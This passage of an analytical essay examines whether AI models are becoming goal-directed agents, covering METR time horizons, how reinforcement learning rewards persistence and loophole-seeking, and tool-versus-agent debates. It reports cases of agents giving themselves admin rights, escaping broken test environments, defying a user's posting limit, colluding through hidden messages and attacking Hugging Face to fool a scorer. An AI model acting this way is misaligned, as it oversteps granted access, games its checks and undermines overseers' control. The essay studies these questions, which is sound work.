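Soares and Christiano were writing when AI could do only short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since tracked how the length has grown. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model about six times per task and fits a curve of the form

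P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
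| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a revision METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered the more recent values by up to 20%. On the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in the three years up to Mythos Preview.

The exact values are much less certain than the trend. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for this table. The January revision changed the set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But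 if the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth after GPT-4 was probably easy for this reason, but the later growth was not.

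METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons on messy work inside those companies are far shorter and, at OpenAI, have grown much more slowly than forecasts implied.

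METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

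### Whether wanting grew too

Soares defines wanting as continuing to return to a target as new obstacles appear, and by that definition it has almost certainly increased. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault, so a model that does it well keeps returning to its target. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

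Some direct evidence also supports the link he describes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The results are preliminary, and more capable models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability.

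Fewer mistakes could explain a good deal of the growth as well. If a system never retries and has a probability *p* of getting each step right, it has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps in a row. This is about 14 steps when *p* is 95%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. The system's horizon can therefore grow 50-fold without the system becoming any more persistent. (The formula is only rough for real models, because their failures aren't independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.)

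Wanting in Christiano's sense is a separate question. METR gives the same model more than a hundred tasks, and the model can do well only if it takes a new target from each prompt. High scores are therefore good evidence that people can still redirect these systems at the start of a task. METR's horizon figures don't measure how a model responds if someone cancels the task halfway through, or how coherently it pursues its target as tasks get longer.

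The evidence up to 2026 seems to favour Christiano on the main point, since models came to handle far longer tasks while still taking their goals from prompts. But it doesn't rule out the behaviour that worries Soares. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face treated the boundaries of their test environment as another obstacle. Soares can also argue that the really long tasks are still to come, because models remain poor at open-ended judgement and nobody has shown that one can run a five-year project. That defence is reasonable provided he can say in advance how long a task must be to test his claim.

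### A bet on novels

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, asked for this kind of prediction in the same thread and made one himself. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which novel was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time. If this happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which puts the probability of both at about 60%.

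Nobody seems to have published the comparison Turner described. The nearest evidence from the time concerns short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports blind comparisons of excerpts of up to 450 words. When the models had only a prompt, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. Further training on an author's books changed the experts' preference. The interviewee in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) still expected AI to mimic a voice before it could write a strong novel from start to finish without guidance.

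Later evidence on whole books fits Turner's prediction less well. *AutoFiction* describes a platform with 41 AI-written books, which early readers found interesting in places but often weak in long-range coherence, dialogue and prose. The first half of Turner's prediction probably failed, but *AutoFiction* doesn't compare these books with published novels. A typical bookshop stocks plenty of mediocre novels, so a direct comparison might have been closer than the readers' complaints suggest.

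The second half would have been hard to settle in any case. One participant objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant, and that a precise test would require real scientific progress. Turner thought people could judge well enough whether a system was tool-like, for example by asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much it seemed to want things.

Failure at novels doesn't clearly support Soares either, because a book can fail for reasons unrelated to staying on target. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) points out that a model can keep a long structure coherent and still write prose that feels synthetic. Christiano had also doubted that foreshadowing was a good example, since an author can decide what will happen, write it down and then put in the hints. The paper's method is similar, in that it turns existing books into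 plans and trains a model to expand a plan into a book in stages. The plan keeps the story on course, and an editor who wanted a different ending could change the plan before the model wrote the first chapter.

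## How reinforcement learning can instil persistence and goals

To see how reinforcement learning rewards persistence, take a model that a company is training to repair faulty programs. The model makes eight attempts at the same fault, and an automatic check gives an attempt 1 point if the repaired program works and 0 if it doesn't. In one common method, the training program compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights accordingly:

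change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × (direction that makes the attempt more likely)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.

The update applies to everything the model did in an attempt, whether or not it helped. If a successful attempt happened to open with a joke, the joke becomes slightly more likely too. Over thousands of attempts, jokes appear about as often in failures as in successes, so these effects roughly cancel. The model rereads an error message and tries a different repair more often in successful attempts, so that behavior keeps getting more likely.

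### A habit that starts at one attempt in ten

Suppose the model has two ways of working. When it is persistent it succeeds 70% of the time, and when it is easily discouraged it succeeds 40% of the time. At first only 10% of its attempts are persistent. A simplified version of training multiplies each habit's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After one round, the persistent share is

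(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.43 ≈ 16%.

Every round multiplies the ratio of persistent to discouraged attempts by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The persistent share reaches 65% after five rounds and about 97% after ten. Real training changes many habits at once and in smaller steps, but it also makes persistence more common.

This training doesn't give the model a goal that outlasts the task. The check scores the attempt when it ends, and nothing the model does afterwards can raise the score. The trained model tries harder within each task, but it could still wait for every request and stop when it has finished. Drexler would call this contingent agency, because it comes from conditions that the builders chose.

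The same process can teach a model to cheat when a task is impossible. If every attempt is honest, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. But suppose that in one attempt out of eight, the model finds the expected answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked and copies it. Relative to the average, that attempt counts for +0.875 and each honest one for −0.125, so the only behaviour that training encourages on this task is cheating.

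Impossible tasks don't have to be common for this to matter. Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible, and a habit of probing for loopholes scores on a tenth of them. Both this habit and the usual one score on 70% of the other tasks. Overall, the probing habit scores on 67% of tasks, against 66.5% for the usual habit. Under the simplified rule, a probing habit that starts at 1% of attempts would reach about 30% after 500 rounds and 95% after 1,000.

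Developers try to remove such tasks, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that technical faults and the scale of its training runs make this difficult. It describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social network that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one training run.

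*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested the effect using four games. Each game deliberately included a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Three motives and one score

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published a "behavioural selection model" that applies similar reasoning to motives. A motivation gains influence over a system if it leads to behaviour that training selects. Training affects motivations only through behaviour, so it can't select between two motivations that lead to the same actions.

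The model that repairs programs could have one of several goals. It could aim to make the program work. It could aim for a high score, and repair the program to get one. Or it could aim for something far off, such as influence over later AI systems, and score well so that its developers won't retrain or discard it. In each case it submits the same working repair and gets the same point, so the score gives no reason to prefer one explanation of its behavior, even after a million repairs.

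The three versions behave differently when the scoring is wrong. If the check also accepts a program that just prints the expected answers, the version that wants a working program will sometimes lose points by doing the job properly. The other two will print the answers whenever that is easier, as long as they don't expect anyone to notice. Flawed scoring therefore favours the worse motives. Perfect scoring would remove that advantage but wouldn't penalise them. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes the same point about the first two motives, which produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

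Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes an AI that wants each individual action reinforced, and one that wants to be deployed regardless of its reward. These differences in motivation would affect how passive an AI is. An assistant that cares only about its score on the present task has little to pursue once the task is over, whereas one that wants people to keep using it has a goal that carries over to the next customer.

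If different motives earn the same scores, the motive a network ends up with depends largely on which one it forms most easily. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare trained models to squirrels. Squirrels that hoarded nuts survived more winters, but a squirrel hoards because it wants to, not as part of a plan to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to build in whatever most easily produces useful behaviour, and they think today's assistants already have something like an instinct to flatter.

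That seems a good reason to doubt that an early system would have the third motive, since a plan to protect a distant goal is far more complex than a habit. It is a weaker reason to expect an active system, because an assistant with an instinct to flatter may still say nothing until somebody asks it a question. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about what happens later, when a much more capable system has inherited a jumble of such impulses and found new ways to satisfy them.

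### Whether reward becomes the thing sought

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is a mistake to describe reinforcement learning as teaching a system to maximise reward. That common description makes the second motive sound almost inevitable. In one of his examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising the rubbish and picking it up. The AI wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button.

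If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But that would train it to press buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in bins. An AI that had come to care about tidying would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people who learn about the brain's reward system don't arrange their lives around stimulating it.

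Turner argues that training favours seeking anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours seeking reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training must favour systems that want reward, because it keeps whatever earns the most reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, the object and red things. The behavioural selection model also leaves open which of these goals a system will acquire. Turner further claims that it is unlikely to be reward.

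Turner makes this claim about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, which include the usual methods for language models. Some other algorithms keep an estimate of future reward for every situation and act on the highest one. Under ideal conditions, such an algorithm is guaranteed to find the largest reward, however far away it is. Turner thinks those conditions are unrealistic because an AI would have to try everything, including actions that would destroy it. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the debate, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner about how far the argument extends, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His objection could matter more if developers combined language models with explicit planning for reward.

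Turner has since given up one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system has learned nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no reward-focused thoughts to strengthen. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepts this in a later post on his website, TurnTrout, and says he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

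He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably tampers with its reward and leaves the task undone. He distinguishes this from gaming a specification, which models often do, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of making it work. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages into rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reasonable evidence against a strong desire for the reward signal. It is weaker evidence against a milder motive, such as wanting to please whoever is grading, which a model can satisfy without tampering with the signal.

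### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The milder motive is easier to test, because a model that wants to please its grader should change its behaviour if it comes to believe that the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, ran such a test at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a compact style of programming while OpenAI's leadership prefers a longer one. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

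grader gap = (rate of compact style when the grader likes it) − (rate when the grader dislikes it).

Suppose the first copy uses the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30%. That 50-point gap means the model mostly follows the grader's preference. The gap would be about zero if the model ignored both parties, and negative if it followed the leadership's preference. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that reads only that graders like the compact style might use it on the assumption that users like it too.

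The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

They also tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The gap was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed far less for a second model, which matched those researchers' impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

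The most worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version was much more likely than the early one to let its honesty depend on what it believed the grader would reward.

This is probably the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model aims for, and not only how hard it tries. However, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, so the evidence doesn't rule out the third motive. They also studied versions with no safety training. In a discussion of related work, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one reader suggested that capability training creates a drive towards reward, which safety training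 either undoes or masks. Someone replied that the drive is "definitely not completely undone", and called the balance between undoing and masking the biggest question.

### A test that failed to start

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety report that accompanied its first reasoning models in September 2024, describes an early case of a model getting round a broken task. OpenAI had given a version of o1-preview without its final safety training a series of hacking exercises. In each one, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. In one attempt, the program failed to start because of a fault in the test.

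The model searched the network for the missing program and found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the system running the test. It briefly tried to repair the program. When that failed, it started a new copy in a way that displayed the hidden text the task had asked for.

OpenAI described this as benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also said that it reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them in an unexpected way. Both descriptions seem fair. An administrator who found a stalled program might well restart it, and the model used its extra access only for the task. But nobody had given it that access, and it didn't check whether the exercise was still worth doing. This was one attempt by one model, so it is good evidence that such behaviour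 can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met the limits of an isolated test environment, but a new model trained for very long tasks often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post its results only on an internal channel, while the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post. The model followed the benchmark and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions so that it could publish, a step on which earlier models had given up.

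Forgetting caused part of the trouble. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember instructions made them follow them for longer. A model that has lost track of a limit may appear to be defying it.

### The incident of July 2026

The largest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on another hacking test, a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Many of them had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, and some of these agents found a way to leave messages where others could read them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face.

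Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' motives on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the text, so they wanted to fool the scorer and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser concern.

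OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions. This difference matters fairly little for the question of motivation, since either way the agents wanted to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. They were also wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the test never checked how an agent had found the text, so this effort didn't improve their scores.

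This evidence has some weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may omit some of the causes of its behaviour, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, though these were often unreliable. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI did, and reports that both out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the main model involved. This fits the account of reward given above, but the report comes from the company that trained the model, which was searching old records with hindsight.

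### A new drive or too much effort

One reading of the incident is that the agents were working far too hard on what people had asked them to do. The choice of tasks discussed on the message board supports this reading. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed there. An unsolved exercise was thus more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that did more reasoning on a task were also more likely to get involved. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the main model had been "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

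OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran a model with the instructions and software that its customers use. A deep-seated drive to gain access would probably not give way so easily. (A model that mainly wanted to please its grader might, though, because new instructions also change what it thinks the grader wants.)

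The other reading is that the agents had acquired aims beyond their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its assigned task would have had no reason to do this. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and some stopped reasoning about their own exercise entirely.

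Still, these aims look more like overgeneralised habits than a private agenda. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the unofficial cooperation began as a generalisation from that. Agents also took on goals from one another without much suspicion. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while they were trying hard to deceive the scorer. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, which does not fit well with a drive for self-preservation.

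Excessive effort therefore explains how the incident started better than how it grew. The agents seem to have combined several tendencies that training had rewarded: to keep trying, to look for ways round an obstacle, to think about the scorer and to help other agents. These are drives in Omohundro's sense, since they appear unless something counteracts them, but none has to be a final goal. The published evidence can be explained without assuming that the agents were hiding a long-term goal, though according to the behavioural selection model, such a goal could have produced much of the same behaviour.

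A plan on the message board could also outlast the agent that made it, and one early organiser handed its work to a later agent with the same exercise. OpenAI had accidentally erased an earlier board and its plans when it rebuilt the affected software a few days before the attack. The next agents started with the same weights and further impossible exercises, and on 8 July one of them set up a new board and asked for help.

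## Whether usefulness pushes builders from passive systems to agents

Developers decide which behaviour to reward in training, and they have good reason to reward what customers will pay for. Even if engineers could build a general AI that only gave advice, customers might prefer one that did the work.

People argued about this long before such systems existed. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk organisation where Yudkowsky worked. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

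Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the program would make it try to trick her. Karnofsky says tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to report it.

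He thought intelligence probably always involves separable steps like these, though he wasn't highly confident. He also thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did, so a tool "ought to be our default picture" of general AI. The system he had in mind was unmotivated as well as passive, and he considered it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything.

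Some people objected that a tool might need to go out and collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could work with the data it had and list what other data would help. Over time, people could let it collect data without review in ways that had proved safe. This is a sensible way to run a project, but it also gradually turns a tool into an agent.

### Software that never asks

Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, disputes the claim about existing software. A computer doesn't ask its owner before reallocating memory, and a car doesn't wait for approval before changing its fuel mix. Factory robots move without asking, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. We mostly notice the software that talks to us, but Yudkowsky thinks programmers usually leave out human advice because it takes too much effort to get or adds too little. He also observes that AI programmers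 tend to be more enthusiastic about self-driving cars than about better maps.

He seems right about most software, but neither the map nor the fuel controller is a very good guide to what people would want from a general system. A fuel controller chooses within a narrow range that engineers have tested, so its owner has little to gain from checking its choices. A general AI might advise on a merger and then on a kitchen extension, and people usually want to hear such advice before anyone acts on it.

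Yudkowsky also objects that a tool would not be safe for hard planning problems. A planner can't score every possible plan, so its answer depends on which plans its search finds as well as on what the user wants. The user may also be unable to check the answer. If the system returns a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence.

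The builders might then ask for plans that people understand, or that satisfy them. Yudkowsky thinks this creates new problems because the search now covers the user's reactions. In an example he borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells her that she will certainly die soon, and she ends her own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

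This example requires a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool chooses a plan for its effects but displays it in a fixed format, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. His reply works for a map but less well for chat assistants, because their training favours wording that raters like. In a comment on the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he didn't completely deny that tools and agents differ in safety. He thought getting the mathematics right wasn't much easier for a tool, even though a tool "sounds safer" in English.

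### How a tool becomes an agent

The short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a good enough tool would recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she controls. Those resources include the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to make the AI an agent with that goal.

Despite the title, the argument doesn't depend on the tool wanting anything. A planner that ranks options by how well they work will rank delegation highly whenever delegation works well. But this applies only if the planner's options include changes to its own role. Google Maps, for example, searches only through roads. One commenter also pointed out that someone could give the system a finite task and tell it to stop afterwards.

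People may hand over control without any such recommendation. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he usually starts by writing a program that answers a question. Once it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He added that learning to do this without making a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

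Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents, but he pictured a programmer who wanted power quickly and ignored conventional wisdom about safety. He thought security measures would do more than theories of friendly AI to stop such a person. The administrator is more ordinary. He isn't racing anyone and he tests his programs first, but he still ends up with agents because he doesn't want to keep pressing the button.

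### Gwern's argument from speed

Gwern Branwen generalized this argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first half of his argument is commercial. If a person has to approve every action, the system can work only as fast as that person, and a competitor that removes that approval step will win.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the AI needs *a* seconds for each one, and a person needs *r* seconds to check it. The whole task then takes

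*n*(*a* + *r*)

seconds. With 50 steps, 10 seconds of AI time and two minutes of checking, it takes an hour and 48 minutes. Without the checks it takes just over eight minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the unchecked version takes 50 seconds, while the checked version still takes an hour and 41 minutes. Improvements in AI therefore do very little for a customer who insists on approving everything, and the cost of insisting grows with each new model.

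As a compromise, a person could approve the plan once and the AI could then carry it out. At the original speed, this takes just over ten minutes, so it keeps nearly all the benefit. It works best when the plan needs little change along the way. On the long, surprising projects that Soares had in mind, the AI would need to change its plan repeatedly, and each change would require either another approval or permission to go ahead without one.

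Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a check costs £1 of someone's time, 2% of steps contain an error, and the person notices half of the errors. Checking then prevents one error per 100 steps, so it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than £100. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to £1,000. A rational builder would stop requiring approval for web searches first, then for small purchases, and might never stop requiring it for house sales. So the commercial argument predicts that builders will steadily require less human approval, but not that they will drop it for every kind of action.

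### Gwern's argument from learning

The second half of the essay makes the more ambitious argument that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose how to learn and think. It can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up, and even how to design its successor.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If it picks each test itself, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests. If it only receives results from randomly chosen temperatures, it needs roughly 2,000 for similar precision. The first approach needs fewer tests because the system uses earlier results to choose the next temperature, not because it gets more data per test or has a better formula for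 interpreting the results.

But a tool could get this benefit too. It could display "test 500 degrees next", and a chemist could run the test and type in the result. Choosing tests well makes the other 1,990 unnecessary, and Karnofsky's tool is allowed to suggest tests. Gwern's argument is stronger when there are too many choices for anyone to approve, such as which part of an image to examine or whether to spend another second on a proof. But these choices happen inside the computation and don't affect the outside world, so hardly anyone would want to approve them.

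An agent in Gwern's sense may therefore still be passive. It could make thousands of choices about what to read and how long to think, all to answer one question, and then halt. The essay gives good reasons to expect systems that choose actions well, but much less reason to expect systems that start work unasked or keep a goal from one task to the next.

The evidence so far also counts against one part of the argument. In a summary quoted in a later forum thread, Gwern says that agents will win "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". One can describe almost any problem that way, but that doesn't make reinforcement learning the best way to acquire general ability. Language models got most of their breadth from pretraining on text they did not select.

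### What people want, and what mistakes cost

Shah agrees that the pressure towards agents is economic. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (January 2019), he writes that a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default for reasons of efficiency, but that this is "not set in stone". If builders favour goal-directed systems because they are useful, and not because the mathematics of rational choice requires goals, they can look for an equally useful alternative instead of only trying to choose good goals.

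People want to achieve their goals, but Shah points out that this requires only that the person and the AI *together* be directed at a goal. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. This arrangement could be very powerful, though he thinks very strong planning probably wouldn't be safe even over a single day.

He accepts a better opposing argument, that goal-directed search can find solutions nobody would have thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. A system that only imitated good players would be unlikely to play it. This is an advantage of goal-directed search, though AlphaGo's search stopped when the game ended.

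Shah adds that a system that might cause a catastrophe is *less* economically efficient, so a safer alternative doesn't need to match it in every other way. The same reasoning applies to smaller accidents. Suppose an agent earns a company £100 a day more than an assistant that asks before acting, but has a one in a thousand chance each day of making a mistake that costs £200,000. The expected loss is £200 a day, so the company should keep the assistant.

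If others would pay for three quarters of the damage, the company's expected loss falls to £50 a day and it gains by switching to the agent. Shah adds that people might also build a dangerous system because they underestimate the danger or feel they are in a race. He hopes it will be possible to convince the people who matter. In an exchange below the post, one reader was about equally pessimistic about both approaches, partly because goal-directed agents have advantages that would be hard to replicate.

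Costly errors don't always deter firms from using automated systems. In August 2012, a fault in the trading software of the American firm Knight Capital lost it about $440 million. Knight soon had to accept a takeover, but other firms kept trading automatically. Knight bore most of that loss itself, whereas an outside company suffered the break-in when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the case where a firm has an incentive to take too much risk because others bear the harm.

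### Whether a passive AI can be useful

Yudkowsky and Soares think passive systems would be less useful for reasons beyond speed and cost. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, part of their online supplement, they write that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". They argue that hard problems such as finding medical cures require a system to take more and more initiative, so companies will train for it. They also think a tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from a tendency to persevere, and that separating them gets harder as tasks get harder.

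Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a lazy AI would stay lazy. Many people who seem lazy start grabbing resources when they sit down to a board game. Yudkowsky and Soares think these people seem lazy in ordinary life mostly because they lack easy ways to get what they want. A much more capable AI would have such options and might take them.

The board game may better support the other side. Someone who works hard to buy every railway in Monopoly usually puts the board away afterwards and doesn't go on to buy real railways. Hard tasks do seem to require that effort, but Yudkowsky and Soares give less reason to think such tasks require a goal that lasts beyond the task.

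Customers also dislike some kinds of initiative. A user who asked only for a flight will want her money back if the assistant also books a hotel, even an excellent one. The market therefore rewards systems that work hard without going beyond the request, although customers can punish only the overstepping they notice.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other claim is that companies can't reliably train any temperament into an AI. They mention that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler" after a change to its instructions. This claim is in slight tension with their observation that companies retrained lazy AIs to work harder, which apparently worked. The two are compatible if companies can change what a model usually does but can't guarantee its behaviour in unusual cases. In that case, commercial pressure could fairly easily make models more active while the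 limits on that activity stayed unreliable.

### The complaints about a lazy GPT-4

A small example of this pressure came in late 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version, had become lazy. When asked for a complete program, it would write part of one and leave a comment telling the user to fill in the rest. On 7 December, OpenAI replied publicly that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. The company said model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

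Seven weeks later, on 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said this version completed tasks like writing code more thoroughly and was meant to reduce cases of "laziness" in which the model didn't finish a task.

The episode partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A weakly motivated assistant annoyed customers, and OpenAI responded within weeks by making it do more. The episode also supports their view that companies have limited control, since OpenAI hadn't meant to produce the laziness. But users wanted the whole program they had asked for, not an AI that acted on its own. A model that wrote the whole program would have been just as passive as before.

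### What arrived first

The main kinds of general system arrived in roughly this order:

| Date | System | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3, offered to developers | Continued whatever text they sent it |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Replied to a user's messages |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Called outside services, such as a travel site, during a conversation |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT | Called GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal that the user typed in |
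| October 2024 | Computer use for Claude | Operated a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Ran errands in a web browser |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Edited files and ran commands in a programmer's project |

By 2026 agents could run for hours, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did.

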